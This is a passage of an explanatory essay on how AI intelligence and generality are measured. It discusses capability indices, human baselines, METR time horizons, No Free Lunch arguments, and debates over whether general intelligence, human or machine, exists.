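The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the same idea to put language models on one scale. Few models have taken all the same benchmarks, because old ones become too easy and new ones replace them. The index therefore estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a steepness s for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit this curve:

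expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a steepness of 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 10 points below it 27%. Two models that have no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models have taken benchmarks from both sets, because those models' scores show how much harder one benchmark is than another.

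The index assumes that capability has a single dimension. This is reasonable for models whose scores on different tasks rise and fall together, but a model that is strong at programming and weak at reading diagrams could get the same number as one with the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

### One factor across all minds?

The essay *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that intelligence is a useful concept for people, animals and machines. It compares intelligence with strength. Mike Tyson is stronger than the writer's grandmother, which means that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, gripping and so on. The question of whether he is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer, because one might box better and the other lift more. "Strength" is still a useful word, because people who are strong in one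 way are usually strong in others.

According to the essay, mental abilities correlate about as closely as measures of physical strength do. The correlation is 0.72 between scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and 0.76 between the grip strengths of a person's two hands. People do better than chimpanzees on both parts of the SAT, and GPT-4 does better than GPT-2. The essay attributes this pattern to brains and artificial networks both being general learners, which improve at many tasks at once when they are larger, better arranged or have more to learn from. It notes exceptions, such as birds, which navigate by instinct.

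Broad comparisons are defensible when one agent is far ahead on almost every task of interest, because any sensible weighting of the tasks then gives the same ranking. But some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. A chimpanzee fails both parts of the SAT because it can't read, which doesn't show that its other abilities are correlated.

The correlations between language models may have another explanation. Krakauer points out that models are not independent samples, as people in a psychological study are meant to be. Developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods, and optimise them for well-known benchmarks. A model trained on more of the web learns from more legal and chemical text, so its scores in both subjects rise even if they don't depend on a shared ability. Later models are also better at almost everything. To test whether this improvement explains the correlations,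 Krakauer removed the average improvement over time, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variation on five benchmarks. The test doesn't rule out the effect of shared data and methods, since two models released in the same month can differ in how much text they learned from.

In the essay's defense, people's abilities also correlate partly because of schooling, as it acknowledges, and the correlation is useful for prediction whatever causes it. A language model that does well on a mathematics benchmark will probably do well on a law benchmark too. But that prediction relies on experience with similar models, and it may fail for a machine built differently, such as AlphaZero, whose skill at chess is no guide to how it would do at law.

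### Separating capability from generality

Hernández-Orallo proposes measuring how general an agent is without comparing it with other agents. He arranges tasks by difficulty and plots the share the agent solves at each level. Capability is the area under this curve. Generality is high if the agent solves nearly everything up to some difficulty and little beyond it, and low if it fails easy tasks while solving hard ones.

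If ψ(h) is the share of tasks solved at difficulty h, then

capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

Three invented agents, tested on difficulties from 0 to 10, show how the formulas work:

| Tasks the agent solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All up to difficulty 5, none above | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Half at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
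| None up to difficulty 5, all above | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

All three agents have the same capability. For the first agent, the integral of h from 0 to 5 is 12.5, and twice that is 25, the capability squared. A rescaled version of generality is 1 for the first agent, 0 for the second and −1 for the third.

In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and several colleagues applied the method to people, other animals and machines. When 496 people solved mazes of increasing difficulty, their average on the rescaled measure was 0.31. About 13% scored below zero, meaning they did relatively badly on the easy mazes. Capability and generality were almost uncorrelated among these people (0.03).

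In another test, 48 people and 12 simple programs completed series of letters. Two of the programs, which looked for arithmetic patterns, were very capable but less general than most of the people, because they solved difficult series with such patterns but failed easy series of other kinds. The researchers also compared people, macaques and six neural networks at recognising distorted pictures of objects. People were the most capable and the most general. People and macaques consistently did well on the least distorted pictures, but none of the networks did. Ten rats had low generality in a test of remembering up to 72 smells, because the number of smells had little effect on their success. Machines were more general than people in one set of reinforcement learning tasks.

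These machines are several years old or very simple, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Each test also covered only one kind of task. An agent that solves every easy maze and no hard ones is general at mazes, but it may not be able to do anything else.

A bigger problem is that someone has to decide how hard each task is. In the 2021 work, 419 programs classified iris flowers by the size of their petals and sepals. A neural network ranked as the most capable when difficulty was measured by how much a flower resembled those of other species, but a simple linear formula came first when it was measured by how many yes-or-no questions it took to identify the flower. The same problem affects comparisons between people and machines. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers is harder for most people than recognising a friend's voice, but it has always been easier for computers. A machine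 that can multiply but not recognise voices therefore looks oddly specialised if difficulty is based on human results, as does a person if it is based on machine results.

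## Measuring machines against human performance

Researchers usually judge a task's difficulty by how well people do it, and describe a machine as below, at or above "human level". The phrase means little unless they say which people they mean.

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the test given to the machine. Suppose a program finds 80% of the errors in a batch of invoices. A school-leaver finds 60% and an experienced bookkeeper finds 85%. The bookkeeper finds only 75% at the end of a ten-hour shift, but 97% with a spreadsheet and a bonus for every error she finds. Any of these four results could serve as the baseline, and the program is above human level by two of them and below it by the other two. Anyone reporting a baseline therefore needs to state the people's training, tools, time and incentives.

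### Missing and weak baselines

Most language model benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of these benchmarks, found that 146 papers reported human performance on the task and 305 did not.

Some human baselines are easy to beat. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, cites a 2023 experiment in which ChatGPT answered 195 questions from the public that doctors had answered on a Reddit forum. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the doctors'. Collins finds the weakness of the doctors' answers more striking than the quality of ChatGPT's. The doctors were replying to strangers, so the result is weak evidence of the quality of the advice they give their own patients.

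A human baseline taken from an older study may not fit a new test. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through psychology experiments, computes 24 of its 31 baselines from the original participants' data. For its visual recognition task, it had only the published statistics from a study in which people looked at photographs. The agents see artificial images that are probably easier, and *CogArena* acknowledges that this gives them an advantage.

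In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed the human baselines in AI evaluations. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) lists the main faults that such reviews have found: samples are small or consist of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models answer different sets of questions, and researchers don't report how uncertain the human result is. That uncertainty can be large. If ten people average 74% on a test and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the true average for people like them could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 85%. A machine that scores 80% could therefore be better or worse than that average.

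Better reporting would at least let readers see these faults. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. It also asks developers to report any differences between the test given to people and the one given to the model.

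### A scale based on the world's population

As a more ambitious remedy, Romero and colleagues propose placing every test question on a scale according to how many of the world's people could answer it. A machine's level on that scale would then mean the same thing whichever test it took.

They began with plain-text questions that large numbers of people had already answered, including school tests from dozens of countries and a reasoning test taken by 168,415 British adults. One question comes from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. It gives a formula for how men walk, n/P = 140, where n is the number of steps per minute and P is the length of a pace in metres. Students had to work out how fast Bernard walks if his pace is 0.80 metres. He takes 140 × 0.80 = 112 steps a minute, so he walks 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour. Only 19% of the students got this right.

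A language model then rates what each question demands on 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or more, using a written description of each level. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover kinds of knowledge, from natural science to everyday customs. The other two measure how unusual the task is and how long it takes (its "volume").

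The next step is to estimate p, the share of the world's population that would succeed. The students' 19% success rate is not a good estimate of p, because the world's population also includes toddlers, people who left school fifty years ago and people who never went. The researchers give a language model the question, the students' success rate and a description of the students. They then use the model to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen person alive in 2025 would answer correctly, allowing for schooling, forgetting, illness and old age.

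The question's level is then

level = −log_B(p)

where B, the base, sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. With B = 10, a question that 10% of people can answer has level 1, and one that 1% can answer has level 2. If 3% of people can answer it, the level is −log₁₀(0.03), or about 1.5. (Romero and colleagues also use an older version of the formula that adds half a level, which would put the same question at 2.)

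Finally, they checked whether the written levels match the estimated rarity of success. For each ability, they took the questions that mainly demanded it and fitted a line through the average estimated difficulty at each written level. The slope gives the base for that ability, which is the factor by which the number of people who succeed falls with each level. The base was about 32 for volume, 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and 1.6 for comprehension. Going up three levels therefore cuts the number of people who succeed by a factor of about 33,000 for volume but only about 4 for comprehension. Without this correction, a machine at level 4 on both scales would look equally advanced on both, even though far fewer people succeed at level 4 on volume than on comprehension.

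With the scales corrected, Romero and colleagues report that current models compare better with people in knowledge than in other abilities. This is plausible, given how much text the models train on. But some of the corrections are rough. For social understanding, the fitted line sloped the wrong way, so questions rated as harder came out as easier, probably because there were too few questions.

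### Can a language model stand in for humanity?

Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues tested their method on a smaller problem. They told a language model how one group of test-takers had done, such as the women or the people from one country, and asked it to predict the success rate among all test-takers.

On ICAR, a set of short reasoning questions, predictions from the five models tested were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average and correlated with the true rates at 0.92 or more. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.71.

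The baseline for these figures uses no language model and assumes that everyone does as well as the group. That assumption was off by 7 points on ICAR, and the models roughly halved the error. On TIMSS, the more varied test, it was off by 13 points, about the same as the best models, but its correlation of 0.83 was higher than any of theirs, so the models were worse at ranking the questions.

Accuracy also varied by country. The predictions correlated with the true rates at about 0.59 in one group of countries, which included the United States, England and Australia, but at about 0.02 in another, which included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues attribute this difference to the Western and English-speaking bias of the models' training text, and see it as a useful measure of cultural distance. It is also a serious weakness in a method meant to represent the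 whole world, most of which is neither Western nor English-speaking.

The models' estimates for the world's population also varied. On TIMSS questions, DeepSeek's estimates differed from the students' real success rates by an average of 9 percentage points, and the other four models' by 43 to 45. For a question that 60% of students answer correctly, an estimate 9 points too low gives a level of 0.29, and one 44 points too low gives 0.80. The scale is a good idea, but it still lacks a trustworthy way to estimate p.

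The world's population is also an odd standard for some purposes. Romero and colleagues concede that it includes babies and people with dementia, so a machine can reach its average more easily than that of healthy, educated adults. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, instead proposes testing a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school and reporting what percentage of them a machine beats in each of ten areas, such as memory, reasoning and learning. Separate results would show weaknesses that a single figure, such as a g score, would hide. But the tests for several of the areas, including learning, mostly don't exist yet.

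### Measuring tasks in hours

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Each model attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. A simple form of such a curve is

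chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

| Model | Added to METR's list | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
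| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first three figures come from METR's original set of tasks and the last two from a larger set. Switching task sets alone can change a result considerably. In January, METR (2026) put GPT-5 at 3 hours 34 minutes on the larger set, but a correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to a fifth.

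METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The larger set has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more. When a model solves nearly all the tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. Estimates below 16 hours are also imprecise. METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

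Some of the uncertainty comes from the human times. METR leaves out failed human attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. If ten people try a task and the four who finish take three hours each, METR counts it as a three-hour task. Many of the longer tasks have only an estimated human time. METR (2026) calculated in March that correcting for errors in the human times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

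The trend is more reliable than any single value. If METR's human times were all 30% too long, every model's time horizon would be 30% too long, but the horizon would still double at the same rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and probably faster towards the end.

A horizon of 12 hours refers to how long a task would take a person. The model usually finishes much sooner. The people METR times are new to the project, and someone who knew the code would be faster, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model can replace an employee for a day and a half. The horizon is also much shorter for other kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen, and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.

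### Equal conditions

METR generally gives people the same instructions and tools as the machines, which is the usual rule for a fair comparison. Burnell and colleagues add that both should get the same worked examples and answer format. They want private questions that could not have been in any machine's training data, and an independent body to check the results.

Identical conditions can still favour one side. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without tiring, whereas people slow down and make mistakes. Short sessions and breaks reduce this problem. Practice is harder to equalise, because a person may need a few trial questions to understand the task, while a model may already have trained on similar ones.

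Tools raise a similar difficulty. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a machine together with its built-in tools, because that is how people will use it. They admit that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. As with the software that raised GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, the result then reflects the machine and its tools together, and comparing it with people's results is fair only if they had the same kind of help.

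Even a fair test measures performance, which is what someone does during the test. It may not reveal their competence, which is their underlying knowledge or ability. For example, a pianist with a broken wrist may be unable to play a sonata they still know. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in his work on language in the 1960s, and Chaz Firestone applied it to comparisons between people and machines in 2020.

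Psychologists who study babies constantly have to work out whether a baby who fails a test lacks the ability or just can't show it. Infants under about nine months don't look for a hidden toy, and Jean Piaget argued that they don't know it still exists. Many later researchers think they do know, but forget to search or can't coordinate the movements. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes a parallel case in which language models had knowledge they could not use to answer a question. Hu and Frank found in 2024 that some small models gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, but did badly when asked which sentences were grammatical.

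Both critics and enthusiasts can therefore easily excuse a failed test by claiming that it hid a real ability. That claim is worth taking seriously only when another test shows the ability, as the sentence probabilities did.

### Two opposite mistakes

People often wrongly credit a machine with human abilities because it behaves as a person would. Mitchell's example is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official inquiry decided the ability was genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or the horse could not see the questioner's face. Hans was using small changes in the questioner's expression to know when to stop tapping.

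A machine's good exam result can mislead because exams written for people rely on assumptions that may not hold for machines, for instance that someone who can answer fifty varied questions about medicine probably hasn't memorised them all. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop giving machines tests designed for humans and develop tests specifically for AI. This would avoid some false conclusions about machines, but comparing them with people would still require tests that both can take.

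The opposite mistake is to fault a machine for being unlike us. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) examines how to compare language models' capacities with human cognition fairly. A machine may fail because of a demand of the test unrelated to the ability in question, or succeed by a method people don't use. Vision research has an example of the second. Researchers had suggested that certain visual puzzles require feedback connections, which the brain has and many artificial networks lack. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that networks might not need them.

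People also tend to judge machines against an inflated idea of human ability, a habit that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". According to the paper, researchers scrutinise the machine's score much more closely than the human one. For example, a critic may complain that a model gives different answers to the same question on different days, although clinicians and admissions officers do too.

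### When the test changes

Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports Mitchell's view that AI is a form of "alien intelligence" and that researchers should study it with the methods psychologists use for babies and animals. Mitchell set out six principles for doing so in AI Magazine in 2026. Mitchell advises researchers to watch for their own tendency to see human traits in machines, run control experiments to rule out other explanations of a result, and vary the questions. They should also investigate how the machine gets its answers, separate performance from competence, and study failures as closely as successes.

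One well-known result did not hold when researchers varied the questions. A 2023 paper reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on four tests of reasoning by analogy. In one test, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to change pqrs in the same way, to pqrt. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave people and several GPT models the same kind of problem with an invented alphabet. If m follows s in the new alphabet, for instance, the answer becomes pqrm. They also tried alphabets made of symbols such as % and &. People did about as well as before, but the models did much worse. The original scores were accurate, but GPT-3's skill depended on the familiar alphabet much more than people's did. These models are now several generations old, and a current one might well solve these problems.

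Asking how a machine gets its answers can lower or raise an estimate of its ability. Mitchell's group gave simplified ARC puzzles to people, o3 and two other models, and asked for both the final grid and the rule behind it. When they got the grid right, people gave the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. For the models' other correct grids, the stated rule was wrong or relied on something irrelevant, such as the numbers that stood for the colours. Counting only correct grids therefore overstated how well the models had grasped the ideas behind the puzzles. When the models saw the puzzles as pictures, however, they sometimes stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid because they had misjudged its size, so the score understated their understanding in those cases.

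The picture and number versions of the puzzles also show how hard it is to give people and models the same test. People saw colours, and the models did best with rows of digits. People would probably do worse if they had to work from digits, but the models could exploit patterns in the digits that people looking at colours never saw.

Mitchell's call for control experiments and repeated studies applies equally to claims about people. In 2007, researchers found that babies preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012, other researchers noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only when it had help, and found that babies chose whichever scene had the bouncing. The original researchers disputed this, and the argument continued until 37 laboratories repeated the experiment with many more babies. In 2024 they reported no significant preference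 for the helper. Few claims about AI systems are checked over seventeen years, and the system would be out of use by then.

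## Whether human intelligence is general

Yann LeCun thinks human intelligence is not general, although anyone who scores machines against people treats it as the model of general intelligence. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said on a podcast, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun wrote with three others, develops this view at length.

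### Specialised for survival

People might call human intelligence general because an educated adult can already do many different things, such as planning a journey, judging distances and thinking about abstract ideas. They might also call it general because people can train for almost any occupation, from plumbing to medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both reasons circular, because each defines generality by what people can do and then presents people as the best example of it.

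Some researchers argue that evolution tuned people to the tasks that mattered for survival. People find walking across a cluttered room easier than playing chess, yet computers mastered chess long before robots could walk well. This mismatch, known as Moravec's paradox, suggests that a task feels easy because our ancestors depended on it, not because it is simple.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history. He is far better than other people, but a programmer can easily write software that beats him. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun attributes this to the brain's limited speed and memory, which restrict how many possible moves a person can search through. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, there are 30^8, or roughly 650 billion, possible sequences of four moves by each side.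 Chess programs skip most of these but still examine far more than any person could.

People rarely notice such limits, because they seldom attempt what they cannot do. Someone with normal eyesight cannot see the ultraviolet patterns that bees see on flowers, and does not notice that anything is missing. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people feel their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their blind spots.

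The chess example shows that human skill has a low limit, not that it is narrow. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) reports the view of Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas that the first large language models were general but not very good. Likewise, a person who is mediocre at a thousand tasks is more general than a chess program.

Tasks that people cannot learn at all would be better evidence of specialisation. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which bats do far better than people. But some blind people learn to detect obstacles by clicking their tongues and listening for the echo, so even this example shows some human ability to adapt.

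### Judging systems by how fast they adapt

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace the goal of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to outdo people at any task people can do and to learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills, since no checklist could cover every possible skill. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, but they reject his use of people as the benchmark.

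Goldfeder and colleagues expect the best systems to be specialists, or teams of specialists. A network that learns several tasks can get worse at each if the tasks compete for its capacity. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins so well partly because its designers built it for that job. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore think that different systems should handle tasks as unlike as predicting protein shapes and folding laundry.

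Goldfeder and colleagues do not specify a unit of speed for their measure. The unit matters because AlphaZero, for example, learned chess in less time than human champions do but needed more games. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave it to others to decide which tasks count as useful. Any overall score for adaptability will depend on that decision, just as other overall scores depend on how heavily they weight each task.

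The definition itself also involves breadth. Most people would consider a system generally intelligent if it could learn to beat humans at everything humans do, even if it were made of specialised parts.

### General or universal

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, means doing well across all computable environments. According to The Decoder, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that a general one could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines.

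A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a fixed list of rules and writes on an unlimited tape. Some of these machines can run any program, and a patient person with enough paper could do the same. Carlsen could follow a chess program's instructions by hand and play as well as the program. But if the program took a billion steps per move, each move would take him about 32 years at one step a second.

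Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, an arbitrary rule that gives a yes or no for every setting of 47 switches contains 2^47, or about 140 trillion, answers. The brain's 100 trillion synapses could not store them all at one answer per synapse.

Hassabis's standard is also too easy to meet. A home computer from the 1980s could run any program if it had unlimited memory and time, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran suggests in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that a universal machine could be much less intelligent than a machine built for a particular program, because it usually runs that program much more slowly.

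Hassabis's better argument is that humans invented chess. Brains that evolved for hunting and gathering also produced science and the Boeing 747, so human abilities extend well beyond the tasks they evolved for. These achievements took many people and centuries of accumulated knowledge, so they are better evidence about humanity than about any single brain. But each engineer still had to learn a trade that did not exist when the brain evolved.

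### Averaging over every possible world

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which explains why every learner needs a prior. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or nasty, so there are 2^8 = 256 ways to label all eight.

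For a yes-or-no problem like this one, the theorem can be stated exactly. Take any finite set of cases and any training set that leaves at least one of them out. Then for every learning algorithm,

average over all labellings of (share of unseen cases labelled wrongly) = 1/2

Suppose a learner has tried six kinds of bowl and found them all nasty. Four possibilities remain for the other two. The table gives the error of three learners under each:

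| True labels of the two unseen bowls | Learner predicts nasty, nasty | Learner predicts tasty, tasty | Learner predicts nasty, tasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasty, nasty | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Nasty, tasty | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Tasty, nasty | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Tasty, tasty | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The general proof uses the same idea. For any unseen case, the labellings come in pairs that differ only on that case. Both labellings in a pair give the learner the same training data, so it makes the same prediction for both and is right about exactly one. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* explains that the theorem counts only unseen cases so that a learner gets no credit for repeating its training data.

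The theorem shows that no algorithm beats all others on every problem, and that data alone cannot prove one algorithm better than another. It holds even for a learner with infinite time and memory. Goldfeder and colleagues restate it as a point about energy, arguing that a finite amount spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. This is a separate argument, which assumes limited resources. It is weaker when tasks have something in common, as when learning to read music for the piano also helps with the violin.

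### Why a regular world is different

An average over all labellings gives each one equal weight, which is the same as labelling every bowl by tossing a fair coin. Six nasty bowls then provide no information about the seventh. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so no algorithm does better than guessing.

Suppose that taste depends on at most one feature. Perhaps only the hot bowls are tasty, or only the dull ones, or every bowl tastes the same. Only 8 of the 256 labellings are then possible, and the six bowls are enough to tell them apart. A learner that considers only these eight always labels the last two bowls correctly, while one that always predicts the opposite gets both wrong. The theorem still holds across all 256 labellings, but the first learner does better on these eight.

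Real data are much more like the second case. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure regularity by how far a computer can compress the data. Almost no random list can be compressed much. At most about two in 10^30 lists of 1,000 random yes-or-no labels can be described in 900 bits or fewer. Goldblum and colleagues greatly compressed the labels of most of the real datasets they tried, including sets of pictures and tables of numbers.

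They also found that a preference for one kind of regularity can work in several fields. They rearranged tables of data about airline delays and advert clicks as pictures and gave them to networks designed for image recognition. The networks learned rules that worked on new cases, although the tables contained nothing like a visual shape. Language models assigned higher probability to simple sequences of numbers than to complicated ones, even before any training.

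One learner can do well across many fields if those fields share enough structure. The theorem applies equally to all learners, so it is no evidence that people are more specialised than others. Whether people are specialised in a more interesting sense depends on how many of the world's regularities they can learn.

### General at which tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines general intelligence only in relation to a set of tasks, how often each comes up, how performance is measured, and a budget of time, data and computing. The first of nine requirements is breadth:

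P(score on a task drawn from μ ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here μ is the distribution of tasks, θ is the pass mark and δ is the share of failures allowed. The other requirements include learning a task with limited practice, benefiting from earlier tasks and estimating one's own chance of success accurately.

Suppose an office administrator is required to be able to do 95% of the tasks in her job, and she passes because she can do 97%. If a tenth of the work is then in Korean, which she cannot read, she can do only 0.9 × 97%, or about 87%, and fails, even though her abilities have not changed.

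Majumdar proves that an agent's generality depends on the distribution of tasks, by putting all the weight on one task the agent does well and then all of it on one it does badly. This is correct but almost trivial, because nobody would measure generality with one task. Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can destroy generality, but the proof does not support this. If a general agent is allowed to fail 5% of tasks, an administrator who can do everything in her job still counts as general when 4% of the work is in Korean, even if she doesn't know the language.

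Majumdar concludes that people do not meet any formal standard of generality, because they do well only on the kinds of tasks their environment and culture have prepared them for. But under this definition, a person or a machine can be general relative to the tasks of human life. The definition is most useful for identifying claims of generality that don't specify the tasks.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that researchers measure generality instead of intelligence. They define generality as a model's average performance on tasks drawn from a stated distribution. Like Hernández-Orallo, they check how success varies with difficulty. They note that the models with the best ARC-AGI scores were not always the ones people preferred on LMArena, where users vote on models' answers.

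One argument that generality does not require a hidden quality called intelligence uses an imagined case in which engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer assumes that a single "athletic intelligence" underlies all three sports, and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. Another simply trains a robot for the best average performance across the three, and succeeds because the robot learns something that transfers between them. The example is unconvincing because the second robot should struggle too if the demands are incompatible, and if something does transfer to all three sports, the first engineer could reasonably call it athletic intelligence.

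Their practical advice doesn't depend on this example. Researchers can check average performance on a stated set of tasks without agreeing on what intelligence is, although they still have to agree on the tasks.

### One intelligence or many

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces many disputes about AI to two views of intelligence. Realists believe that a single process underlies all intelligence, that science can discover it, and that we can rank people, animals and machines by how closely they approach it. Pluralists believe that there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to a particular body and environment, and that no common scale can rank them. Many researchers hold views in between.

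One of the pluralists' examples is the desert ant, which keeps track of how far and in which direction it has walked. An ant that ends up 30 metres north and 40 metres east of its nest can therefore take the direct 50-metre route home. This method works well on open, featureless ground but badly in a forest, where obstacles block the direct route and landmarks are more useful. Pluralists conclude that no method of navigation is best everywhere.

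Realists can reply that ants and people use different means to solve the same problem, finding a good route with limited information. Pluralists answer that human observers impose their own description when they call it "the same problem". That answer seems too strong, since we can put an ant and a person at the same spot and measure how directly each gets home. But the result would not show which of them is more intelligent overall.

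Pluralism also has a problem, because if every strategy that suits its environment counts as intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that pluralists would do better to study more specific properties, such as how dangerous a system is.

Like pluralists, LeCun and his co-authors see human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities. But they also want to rank systems by how fast they adapt, which is closer to realism.

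### The claim that human-level AI has arrived

In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that language models were already general. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was far slower than today's computers.

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a fuller case in Nature in February 2026. They require breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and real competence within each. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they do not require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of thinking, or superhuman ability.

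Chen and his colleagues then describe three levels of evidence. The first is adequate conversation, which they say language models have reached. In a 2025 experiment, people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of Turing tests, more often than they chose the humans. The second includes achieving gold-medal results in academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the best models have done both. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Hardly any person reaches that level, so Chen and his colleagues do not think a machine has to reach it to count as generally intelligent.

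The argument is strongest as a case for judging machines and people by the same standard. We accept that a stranger has general intelligence after a short conversation, without examining her brain. If a machine provides much more evidence of the same kind, anyone who denies that it has general intelligence needs a standard that it fails and ordinary people pass. Making things up is not enough to rule a machine out, because people have false memories too. Lacking a working body is not enough either, since Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent.

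Chen and his colleagues give a weaker answer to the objection that models need far more examples than children. According to Daily Nous, they say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. This is true of chess skill, but if intelligence is the ability to learn, the faster learner is probably more intelligent.

They also assume that people have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does. LeCun could therefore accept all their comparisons and still reject the conclusion.

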